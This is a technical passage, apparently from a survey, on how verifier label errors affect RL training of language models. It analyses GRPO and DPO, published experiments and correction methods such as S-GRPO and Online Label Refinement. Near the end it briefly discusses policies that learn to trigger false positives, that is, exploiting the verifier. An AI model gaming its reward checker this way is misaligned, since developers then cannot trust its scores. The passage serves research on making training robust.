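$$\beta\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_c \mid x)}\right)$$

While the penalty is active, the push on the chosen solution is 1 + λ times as strong as the push against the rejected one. In the example with gradients of lengths 1 and 2, any λ above 1 would make the chosen solution's probability rise again. Once that probability returns to the reference level, the penalty disappears and the loss is the plain DPO loss.

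Neither remedy corrects wrong labels, and both change which errors do the most harm. A likelihood term trains the policy to imitate every chosen solution, even after the margin is large. Chosen solutions with wrong answers, or with right answers reached by unsound reasoning, therefore do more harm, while correct solutions that were rejected matter relatively less. This suits a rule-based checker, which rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it makes reading the chosen solutions more worthwhile. DPO-Positive carries less of this risk because its extra term has no effect once the chosen solution is at least as probable as it was before training.

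## How much label error online training tolerates

An online run can use millions of labels, so some will always be wrong. Random errors mostly slow GRPO down, even at high rates. Wrong reference answers are worse because they reward the same mistake every time the problem comes up. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger can do far more harm than either.

### Why random errors shrink the signal

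Suppose the verifier's errors depend only on whether a solution is right. The average observed reward is then

observed reward = false-positive rate + J × true reward

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant term. On average, this leaves the clean signal multiplied by J, so the expected update shrinks but keeps its direction.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, which the errors also change. In a large group where the verifier accepts a share q of the solutions, the expected advantage of a right solution exceeds that of a wrong one by

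$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The earlier verifier has 6% false positives, 10% false negatives and J = 0.84. On a problem that the policy solves 25% of the time, its errors reduce this gap from 2.31 to 1.89, or by 18%, which is close to the 16% that J alone suggests. On a problem that the policy solves 2% of the time, the gap falls from 7.14 to 3.15, or by 56%, because there are about three times as many false positives as right solutions, which raises the standard deviation. By the same formula, false negatives reduce the gap most on problems that the policy nearly always solves.

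### Learning, drift and collapse

At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Rad and colleagues presented a model of how these updates add up over a run. It treats each problem as a separate choice among a few recurring lines of reasoning, some right and some wrong. In the simplest version, with one of each, the probability p of a wrong solution changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

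where η is the learning rate and σ(p) the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Every factor except J is positive. If J is positive, p falls towards zero and the policy learns. If J is zero, p has no systematic trend and only drifts with the luck of sampling. If J is negative, p rises towards one and accuracy collapses.

According to Rad and colleagues, when J is positive, noise delays learning but does not change where it ends. They estimate that a run with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as one with clean labels. The delay can be much longer late in training, because p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² with clean labels but only in proportion to 1/t with any false negatives. For the verifier with J = 0.84, their late-stage formulas imply about 1.8 times as many steps to reach a failure rate of 1%, and 5.6 times as many to reach 0.1%.

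The model assumes small updates, fresh samples from the current policy and label errors that depend only on whether the solution is correct. It also assumes that the policy sometimes solves the problem, since otherwise there is no correct solution to reinforce. Because it treats problems separately, it cannot describe how learning from one problem helps or harms performance on another.

Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, using unit tests as the verifier and flipping labels at random. The policy solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

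| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect. The noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one after 1,410 steps, so the experiment supports the claim about rate but does not settle the claim about fate. Over those steps, the gain was roughly proportional to J. It was just over 70% of the clean gain at J = 0.7, and 40% or 23% at J = 0.3.

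At J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their late-stage rates, but by those rates the run without false negatives should have done better, and it did worse. The standard deviation is a better explanation. At the policy's starting accuracy and with groups of eight, the expected advantage gap is about 25% larger when all the errors are false negatives.

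The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the improvement at J = 0.3, probably in part because there are many more ways to break a working program than to repair a faulty one. Rad and colleagues suggest another cause. Answers that ran past the length limit automatically received a reward of 0, which may have pushed J even lower.

### When noise changes the final accuracy

A penalty on the distance from the reference model (a KL penalty) changes the prediction. The reward lowers p, the penalty pulls it back towards its starting value, and the policy settles where the two balance. A smaller J weakens the reward's effect, so the policy settles closer to where it started. For example, suppose clean labels would raise the policy's success rate from 50% to 90%. In the model of Rad and colleagues, flipping 30% of the labels at random would make the rate level off at about 75%, and further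 training would not raise it.

When the training budget is fixed, label errors that slow learning can also lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues with both a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes, in which random label flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. These runs also left out clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the noisy baseline's accuracy by about 6 points, so the unusual set-up probably caused some of the loss.

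### Flipping 40% of the questions

The best-known evidence of tolerance comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, and without a KL penalty. They flipped the labels of all four sampled solutions for a randomly chosen share of questions. With clean labels, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. It still reached 72.02% with 40% of the questions flipped, but training failed at 50%, where J is zero.

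Most of the 70-point rise did not depend on correct labels, so the 3.8-point loss at J = 0.2 is larger than it looks. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded 40 stock phrases such as "we know that". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the solutions became too long to finish. By this comparison, checking the answers added only 5.6 points to the peak, and the flips removed about two thirds of that gain.

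Other models were less robust. Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated 40% flips but learned more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 at 30% flips, where J is still 0.4 and Rad and colleagues' model predicts slower learning, not collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning ability. PPO may have contributed, because it takes its baseline from a second network rather than the group. If the policy fails all four attempts at a flipped question, all four get a reward of 1, and PPO reinforces them, whereas GRPO would give each an advantage of zero.

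### Why flips per question and per solution differ

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows that flipping every reward in a GRPO group changes the sign of every advantage, because each reward r becomes 1 − r and the standard deviation stays the same. If this happens to a share ε of the groups, the average advantage is exactly 1 − 2ε times what it would be with correct labels. A group whose solutions are all right or all wrong still produces no update.

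Flipping solutions independently gives the same J but a noisier update. If all eight solutions to a problem are wrong and 10% of labels are flipped at random, the verifier has a 57% chance of accepting at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that solution gets an advantage of +2.65, which moves the policy in an arbitrary direction on a problem that should have produced no update. Groups in which every solution is right or every solution is wrong are common, and DAPO's filter cannot discard them once a flip has given them mixed labels.

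On hard problems, flipping each solution's label independently also weakens the useful signal more than flipping all of a question's labels together, because independent flips raise the standard deviation of rewards within the group. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time and the group is large, a 10% chance of flipping each label leaves about half of the clean advantage gap between correct and incorrect solutions, whereas a 10% chance of flipping all the labels together leaves 80% on average.

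Lv and colleagues, by contrast, flipped the labels for whole questions because they expected flipping them one solution at a time to slow convergence without much affecting the final result. Plesner and colleagues ran experiments that suggest otherwise, at least for code. They trained two models on 374 short Python problems and scored them by the average share of unit tests passed on 90 other problems. The table gives the best score in each run.

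| | Clean labels | 10% of groups flipped | 10% of solutions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.0% | 89.1% | 86.4% |
| GLM4-9B | 90.5% | 90.0% | 86.6% |

The last column comes from only one or two runs per model, but both models show the same pattern. When whole groups were flipped, Qwen3-8B's late-training scores stayed within one point of the clean average at flip rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

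### Why a wrong reference answer is not a random flip

When a reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct solution but accepts only the wrong solutions that match the reference, so the other wrong solutions are still labeled correctly. If the reference answer for Natalia's clips were 24, the false-negative rate would be 100%, the false-positive rate 50% (three of the six wrong solutions) and J = −0.5. The model of Rad and colleagues predicts that the policy would learn to answer 24.

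If the policy never produces the listed wrong answer, every solution gets a 0 and the policy learns nothing from that problem. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such a label *inactive*, and calls a wrong label *active* if the policy can produce it.

A dataset with 10% wrong references therefore mixes many problems where J is 1 with some where it is zero or negative. Whether the policy answers new problems correctly depends on how well it generalises from the correctly labelled ones, which the average J does not measure. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* reports that correctly and wrongly labelled problems improve at similar rates early in training and diverge later. The policy may at first apply what it learns from the correctly labelled problems to the others, then start to fit the wrong answers.

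A wrong reference answer rewards the same error on every pass through the data, which gives the policy repeated chances to learn it. The random flips in the experiments above were less persistent. Lv and colleagues plot 150 steps, which cover at most about 19,000 of their 57,000 problems, so the policy had little chance to train on the same flipped question twice. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up.

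### Training on answers that are really wrong

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang directly measured the damage from wrong reference answers. They started from an earlier result by Shao and colleagues, who had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers to DeepScaleR problems and found that its MATH-500 accuracy came within 5% of that of a model trained on clean data.

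Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers by hand and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the dataset, and in other cases the answer checker had missed an equivalent form. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists using Math-Verify and a GPT-5 judge. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. They then checked 100 examples by hand and found no errors by the judge, which puts its error rate below about 3%.

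Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the cleaned set with GRPO, using groups of 16, three passes and no KL penalty. The model trained only on wrong answers scored lower than the one trained on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500 (45 problems), 10.0 on the AIME competitions and 8.5 on the AMC competitions. The AIME figure is the least certain because the two AIME tests together have only 60 problems.

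The policy still solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, although J was zero or negative on every problem. Training with wrong references can still teach the policy to box its answers, because the checker accepts only answers it can extract. A run that rewarded any boxed answer did as well or better, so the wrong references apparently taught the policy nothing more than boxing.

The wrong answers were easy to learn because the model had generated them itself. The average training reward was 149% higher than in the clean run, while the policy's solutions became shorter and less varied. On AIME, solutions averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 in the clean run.

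References chosen at random did even more harm, leaving the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. This is surprising, because a policy should rarely match a random number, so most such labels should be inactive. The rare matches may be the cause, since a single accepted solution in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, however poor its reasoning.

Zhu and Kang also mixed wrong and correct references. The average loss over five benchmarks grew steadily, from 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. The trend supports their conclusion that no level of noise is safe, but a loss of 1.5 points is too small to establish with one answer per problem on tests of this size.

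The damage was clearer when the policy had several attempts, as measured by pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled solutions solves. The policy trained only on wrong answers beat the untrained model at k = 1 but fell up to 6.1 points behind it at larger k. The policy trained on correct answers stayed ahead of both. Training on wrong answers therefore narrowed the range of problems the policy could solve at all.

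### Five algorithms that did not help

Zhu and Kang then tested whether a better algorithm could make up for 50% of the references being wrong. They tried five methods: Dr. GRPO, DAPO, SAPO, TIS and PGFC. SAPO replaces fixed clipping with an adaptive form. TIS, added to DAPO, corrects for differences between the sampling and training software. PGFC corrects the gradient for a known error rate, and they gave it the true rate.

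None of the five methods beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels. Pass@k did not improve either. This is understandable, because none of the methods identifies which problems have wrong references. DAPO's filter, for example, removes inactive wrong labels, which were harmless, and keeps the active ones.

All this noise was artificial, but natural errors had similar effects in another domain. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 62% of them. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1, on both the original and corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version. Losses in models this large suggest that scale alone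 does not protect a policy from wrong references.

### Evidence that moderate noise costs little

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a more reassuring result. They replaced a share of the reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer and trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO. With up to 30% wrong references, test performance stayed close to that of clean training in most settings. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept improving with up to 70% wrong references. The Llama models deteriorated at 50% and above, as did Qwen on graph puzzles, which are rare in pre-training data.

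The training rewards help explain why the two families differ. On mathematics, wrong references usually lowered the reward because they were harder for the policy to fit. Llama's reward hardly changed even when most of the references were wrong, so the model fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones. In runs on only eight correctly labelled problems, Llama also reached its maximum reward sooner than Qwen and more often gave right answers that its reasoning did not support. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers.

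Training before reinforcement learning could change how much label error a model tolerates. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. The model then learned well from reinforcement learning even when 70% of the references were wrong. Training on the worked solutions alone produced no meaningful improvement at that noise level, and training on the mathematical text followed by solutions without the reasoning produced only modest gains.

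### How far the two studies disagree

Both studies built their noise from a model's own mistakes, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong references | Re-checked wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The trained model's most frequent wrong answer |
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Training problems | 12,769 | 2,048, each solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts |
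| Passes through the data | 3 | About 15 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL penalty | None | Weak (0.001) |
| Scoring | One answer, most probable token at each step | Average of 16 random samples |

The results conflict less than the titles suggest. If the loss that Zhu and Kang measured grows linearly between 10% and 100% noise, 30% wrong references would cause a loss of about three points. A gap of that size could still count as "close" on a training curve. Some of the references labeled wrong in the second study may also have been right. At the contamination rate that Zhu and Kang found, a nominal error rate of 30% would actually be about 25%.

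The second study also needed fewer correct labels. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight problems, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 30 points, and a run with 2,048 problems was no better at the same step. With 30% of 2,048 references wrong, about 1,430 correct ones remain, far more than the model needed for most of its gain. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the policy with clean labels kept improving for about 600 steps, so wrong references could prevent more improvement. The lower learning rate and the KL penalty in the second study may also have limited how far the policy moved towards wrong answers.

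However, Rahman and colleagues used the model's most frequent wrong answer as each wrong reference, so nearly all of these references should have been active. This difference makes the Qwen models' tolerance more impressive.

The two studies suggest that for Qwen models on mathematics, having up to 30% wrong references lowers scores by about three points at most, and possibly by no measurable amount. Neither study establishes a level below which wrong references do no harm. A developer using a Qwen model can reasonably start training with a few per cent of wrong references and correct them as they are found. These results give much less assurance for a Llama model, or for a subject that pre-training covered thinly. In those cases, a short trial run with deliberately corrupted references would show how much cleaning the data needs.

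## Correcting for label errors during online training

Random label errors shrink GRPO's average update but don't change its direction, so a developer who knows how often the verifier errs can try to undo the shrinkage during training. Most methods do this by adjusting the rewards or their weights, without identifying which labels are wrong. Wrong reference answers require a different approach because the label itself has to change.

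### Backward correction

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the verifier as a channel that flips labels at random, at one rate for right solutions and another for wrong ones. Their *backward correction* needs both rates. It replaces each observed reward with

$$\text{corrected reward} = \frac{\text{observed reward} - \text{false-positive rate}}{J}$$

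For the earlier verifier with 6% false positives, 10% false negatives and J = 0.84, an accepted solution gets a reward of 0.94 / 0.84 = 1.12 and a rejected one gets −0.06 / 0.84 = −0.07. The verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions, so the average reward for a correct solution is 1 (0.9 × 1.12 − 0.1 × 0.07). The average for a wrong solution is 0 (0.06 × 1.12 − 0.94 × 0.07). Individual rewards are still wrong whenever the label is wrong, but their averages equal the true rewards.

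Dividing by J causes problems when the verifier is poor. At J = 0.1, the corrected rewards of an accepted and a rejected solution differ by 10, so random errors in individual labels dominate the updates. Estimating J as 0.05 instead of 0.1 would double that difference to 20.

### Why GRPO cancels the correction

In the group of eight solutions to the problem about Natalia's clips, the verifier accepted two and rejected six. The corrected reward is 1.12 for each accepted solution and −0.07 for each rejected one. The mean is 0.226 and the standard deviation is 0.515, so each accepted solution has an advantage of (1.12 − 0.226) / 0.515 = +1.73, and each rejected one has −0.58. The uncorrected rewards gave the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to all the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor that multiplies them.

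A correction therefore has to come after this normalisation, or the normalisation has to change. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues apply their correction after it. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction still changes the advantages, from +0.75 and −0.25 to +0.89 and −0.30.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, keep the division but change what GRPO divides by. They use the square root of an estimate of the variance that the true rewards would have:

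$$Z = s^2 - \frac{m\,f(1-f) + (1-m)\,a(1-a)}{J^2}$$

Here s² is the sample variance of the group's corrected rewards, m is their mean, a is the false-positive rate and f is the false-negative rate. The subtracted term is the variance that the label errors add. If Z is negative, as it can be in a small group, the method uses a small positive number instead.

When two of eight solutions are accepted, the correction raises the advantage of an accepted solution from +1.73 to +1.93. When one is accepted, its advantage rises from +2.65 to +3.41. The correction is larger in the second case because label errors inflate the standard deviation most when the policy rarely succeeds. But a lone acceptance is also the most likely to be a false positive, so the correction makes each update noisier.

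### Estimating the rates before training

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the method with reward models, which judge a solution without a reference answer. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of GSM8K's training problems, about 1,500, which were the only ones that needed known answers. They made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers, then counted how many wrong answers each reward model accepted and how many right ones it rejected.

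With 747 answers of each kind, the theoretical guarantee limits the error in J to about 0.11, or roughly 20% of its value for these reward models. Ordinary sampling error would be less than half of that. A more serious concern is that answers with altered numbers may not resemble the policy's own mistakes. If the altered answers are easier to spot, the estimated false-positive rate will be too low and the correction too weak. The policy's mistakes also change during training, while the estimate stays fixed.

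The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training with Dr. GRPO.

| Policy | Reward model | Estimated J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |

The largest gain was 6.7 points. The same two policies gained only 1.5 and 0.1 points on programming problems, where the reward model was much worse (J = 0.24).

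The GRPO experiments include an accidental check on how much scores vary between runs. El Mansouri and colleagues tried correcting the rewards while keeping the ordinary standard deviation, which should change nothing, as the Natalia example shows. With the first reward model, Qwen3-0.6B scored 72.8% this way and 76.5% with no correction. This 3.7-point drop more likely reflects chance differences between equivalent runs, though they took it as evidence that the normaliser must change too. The full correction scored 79.1%, 2.6 points above the uncorrected run, so this gain and the two-point gains in the table may also be due to chance.

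### Forward correction and re-checked rejections

The *forward correction* of Cai and colleagues needs only the false-negative rate f. It weights the gradient of each accepted solution by f and each rejected one by −(1 − f), so that the average update points in the same direction as with correct labels. The average weight is (1 − f) × f − f × (1 − f) = 0 for a correct solution and −J for a wrong one, where J is 1 minus the sum of the false-negative and false-positive rates.

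With a false-negative rate of 10%, the weights are +0.1 for accepted solutions and −0.9 for rejected ones, so the policy learns mainly by moving away from rejected solutions. False positives still slow learning because they lower J, but the developer does not need to know how common they are. The weights stay small even when J is close to zero. Cai and colleagues found that both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and that learning was faster with the forward correction and remained stable under heavier noise.

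A developer can estimate the false-negative rate during training by re-checking some of the rejected solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues send about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 solutions, and the model re-checks 60 of the 600 rejected ones and finds that five are right. This suggests that about 50 of the 600 were wrongly rejected. If nearly all the accepted solutions are right, there are about 450 right solutions in total, and the false-negative rate is about 50 / 450, or 11%.

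One batch gives only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for five in 60 corresponds to a false-negative rate between about 5% and 21%, so the estimate should average over many batches, though not so many that it lags behind changes in the policy. The small model's mistakes also bias the estimate. If the checker wrongly rejected no solutions but the small model accepted 5% of wrong answers, the estimate would still be 7%. Re-checking some accepted solutions in the same way would give the false-positive rate that the backward correction needs.

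The forward correction did best in a test where the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Some methods that check every rejection a second time produce similar gains. They take more computation but also correct the individual labels.

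### Is the correction just a higher learning rate?

It is unclear what a correction adds if random errors do not change the direction of the average update. In Dr. GRPO, the backward correction with a single pair of error rates multiplies every advantage by 1/J, and raising the learning rate would apparently do the same. It is also unclear what the forward weights above add, because they equal the observed reward minus the constant 1 − f, and subtracting a constant does not change the expected gradient.

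The effect of the correction depends partly on the KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that when the strength of this penalty, β, is fixed, noisy rewards lower the success rate at which the policy settles. Raising the learning rate does not raise this success rate, because it scales the reward and the penalty together. Dividing only the rewards by J restores the balance between them that clean labels would have given. Multiplying β by J instead restores the same balance, so in Dr. GRPO the correction is equivalent to a higher learning rate combined with a weaker penalty. Adam-family optimisers divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels the change in learning rate and leaves mainly the weaker penalty.

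In GRPO, label errors shrink the signal more on some problems than on others, so restoring it takes a different multiplier for each problem, which a single learning rate cannot provide. The correction's modified normaliser is meant to provide these multipliers, although a group of eight responses gives it little information.

Noise can also do more than slow learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes GRPO runs on GSM8K that trained small Qwen2.5 models with randomly flipped labels. Sampling many more solutions per problem did not close the accuracy gap with clean training. More samples make each update less noisy but do not undo the shrinkage, so the result is little evidence about whether a higher learning rate would help. Uncorrected noise may also damage other abilities. Gupta and Joshi cite a run by Cai and colleagues in which Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy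 on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

The experiments with Dr. GRPO do not rule out the simpler explanation that the correction helps by weakening the effective penalty. When El Mansouri and colleagues flipped labels to give J = 0.7, Llama-3.2-1B scored 59.8% on GSM8K without correction and 71.0% with it, but only 65.7% with clean labels. At best, a correction for label noise should match clean labels. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but a weaker effective penalty would explain the result as well, and it would have helped the clean run too. Their main tables compare the correction only with unchanged settings. A fairer test would include an uncorrected run with a retuned learning rate and β.

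### S-GRPO: less weight on unbalanced groups

Noise-corrected GRPO raises the weight of groups with a single accepted solution, but *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lowers it because of how much one false positive can distort a group's advantages. In a group of eight, the advantages are off by a total of 5.3 if the only accepted solution is a false positive, and by 3.5 if the false positive is one of four accepted solutions.

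Their method, S-GRPO, assumes that each label is flipped with the same probability p, whether the solution is right or wrong. For each group, it estimates the true share of right solutions from the accepted share q:

$$t = \frac{q - p}{1 - 2p}$$

with t limited to values between 0 and 1. It then multiplies all the group's advantages by

$$w = (1-2p)\,\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{q(1-q)}}$$

This weight minimises the expected squared difference between the weighted advantages and the advantages that would result from correct labels. The table lists the weight for groups of eight.

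| Solutions accepted | 1 or 7 | 2 or 6 | 3 or 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10% | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| p = 15% | 0 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

At p = 10%, a lone accepted solution has an advantage of +1.11 instead of +2.65. At p = 15%, the policy learns nothing from such a group. S-GRPO and noise-corrected GRPO differ because El Mansouri and colleagues try to make the average update correct and accept more noise in each one, while Shen and colleagues accept a biased average to reduce noise. The bias affects the hardest problems, where a single success may be the only useful signal.

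Shen and colleagues developed the method mainly for solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, but these fit its assumptions poorly. They cite measurements by Zheng and colleagues in which 3.5% to 51.8% of correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, depending on the model and benchmark, so no single p suits every problem. These errors also don't flip labels at random with equal probability in both directions.

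S-GRPO did clearly better than GRPO in a test with randomly flipped labels. With 10% of individual labels flipped, GRPO learned more slowly. With 20% flipped, it made no meaningful progress in the first 100 steps, though it might have improved later. S-GRPO kept improving at both noise levels.

Shen and colleagues also trained three models on 8,500 MATH problems without adding noise. The table gives their average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

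| | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.5% | 53.5% | 56.0% |

S-GRPO beat Dr. GRPO by 2.2 to 2.5 points, but for the two larger models the Dr. GRPO scores come from earlier publications. Shen and colleagues scored their own runs by averaging the three checkpoints that scored highest on the benchmarks. This favours runs whose scores fluctuate, and the published scores may not have had the same advantage. S-GRPO beat their own GRPO runs by 1.5 to 4.5 points, which is a fairer comparison.

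The choice of p affected the course of training more than the final accuracy. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, p = 10% raised accuracy from 49% to 54% within 50 steps, after which accuracy dipped temporarily. With p = 15%, the model improved more slowly and steadily and reached a similar accuracy by step 100.

### Online Label Refinement: replacing suspect references

None of the methods above changes a wrong reference answer. Online Label Refinement (OLR), the method proposed in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, does. On each pass through the data, it records the most common final answer among the policy's solutions to a problem, and that answer's share of the solutions. After an initial phase, for which five passes worked best, it uses the current most common answer as the reference if two conditions hold:

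- **Rising share:** a straight line fitted to the recorded shares rises by more than a threshold, for which 0.05 per pass worked best.
- **Stable answer:** the current most common answer is also the one that has led most often so far.

Otherwise, the original reference stays in use.

Suppose the reference answer to the problem about Natalia's clips is wrongly 24, and the policy writes eight solutions on each pass. On the first pass, 24 is the most common answer, with three solutions. On the next four passes, 72 is the most common, with three, four, five and then six solutions. The leading answer's share has risen by 0.10 per pass, and 72 has led on four of the five passes, so OLR replaces 24 with 72.

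The method relies on the policy learning the right answers to wrongly labelled problems from the correctly labelled ones. A theorem in the same work gives conditions for this. The policy must initially find the right answer more probable than the wrong reference, and the share of wrong references must stay below

$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

where G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how much learning on the former helps on the latter. If the advantages are equally large, the limit is 50% when γ = 1 but only 20% when γ = 0.25. Above the limit, the wrong answers win.

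The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems with GRPO. The inactive wrong references were texts that the policy would almost never produce, and the active ones were the policy's own wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8% before training.

| Wrong references | Inactive: GRPO | Inactive: with OLR | Active: GRPO | Active: with OLR |
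|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

OLR raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones. The gains vary irregularly with the noise level, so the individual figures are uncertain. At 90% active noise, OLR only kept the policy from getting worse than it was before training. With 4,000 problems and half the references wrong, it added 5.6 points with inactive labels and 3.6 with active ones.

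With 50% active noise, training on majority votes alone reached 36.9% accuracy, compared with 41.9% for OLR, so the original references were useful even when half of them were wrong. Discarding the problems with the largest loss, a standard defence in other kinds of machine learning, lowered accuracy to 18.1%. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all the solutions in a group have the same label, so this filter keeps problems that give the policy no training signal.

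In this run, OLR replaced labels with majority answers that met both conditions, and over 90% of these were correct, compared with under 70% of the other majority answers. Dropping either condition reduced the accuracy of the selected answers by about 20 points. But the experiment created its active labels during training from the policy's current mistakes. If these labels changed from pass to pass, unlike wrong references in a real dataset, no single wrong answer was rewarded for long, which would have made it easier for the right answer to become the most common.

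### When the majority entrenches a mistake

A rising share shows only that the policy is becoming more consistent. If the wrong reference of 24 is already the policy's most common answer, training rewards it on every pass. Its share might grow from three solutions to seven over five passes. That would meet both conditions, so OLR would keep 24 as the reference.

OLR can also damage a correct label. Suppose the correct label is 72, but the policy increasingly reads "half as many" as "twice as many" because of what it has learned from other problems. The answer 144 could then become a stable and rising majority, and OLR would start to reward it. Sampling more solutions would not help, because it only makes the majority vote more likely to match the policy's most probable answer, which in this case is wrong.

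The risk is therefore highest for hard problems and for misconceptions that affect many problems. A developer can reduce it by having a stronger model or a person review each proposed replacement that differs from the original reference. This would not reveal wrong references that agree with the majority answer, so the review should also include a random sample of problems where the two agree.

### Choosing a correction by type of error

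Few real verifiers make purely random errors at known rates. For those that do, the choice of correction depends on the training algorithm. With Dr. GRPO, a developer can tune the learning rate and multiply β by J, without changing the rewards. With GRPO and large groups, a developer can use the modified normaliser of El Mansouri and colleagues to adjust the update for each problem. S-GRPO suits small groups better, because their variance estimates are unreliable, provided the developer is willing to have the model learn less from the hardest problems.

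If the checker rejects right answers because of their format, the best remedy is to fix the checker. When that is impractical, a small model such as TinyV can re-check every rejection and correct the labels. The forward correction is an alternative that needs only a sample of re-checks, but it still penalises every right answer that the checker rejects.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found no consistent gain from forward correction when reference answers were wrong, so wrong references need to be replaced. OLR is worth trying if the run makes well over five passes through the data and the policy already favours the right answer on most problems. A shorter run would provide too little history to determine whether an answer is stable.

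If the policy can learn to trigger false positives, none of these corrections is safe. Gupta and Joshi found no test of the backward or forward correction against such errors, and the forward weights would not change if false positives became more common. S-GRPO gives a group little weight when only one solution in eight uses a trick that triggers false positives, but gives it the largest weight once half of them do, because the group is then balanced.

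## Preventing the policy from exploiting the verifier
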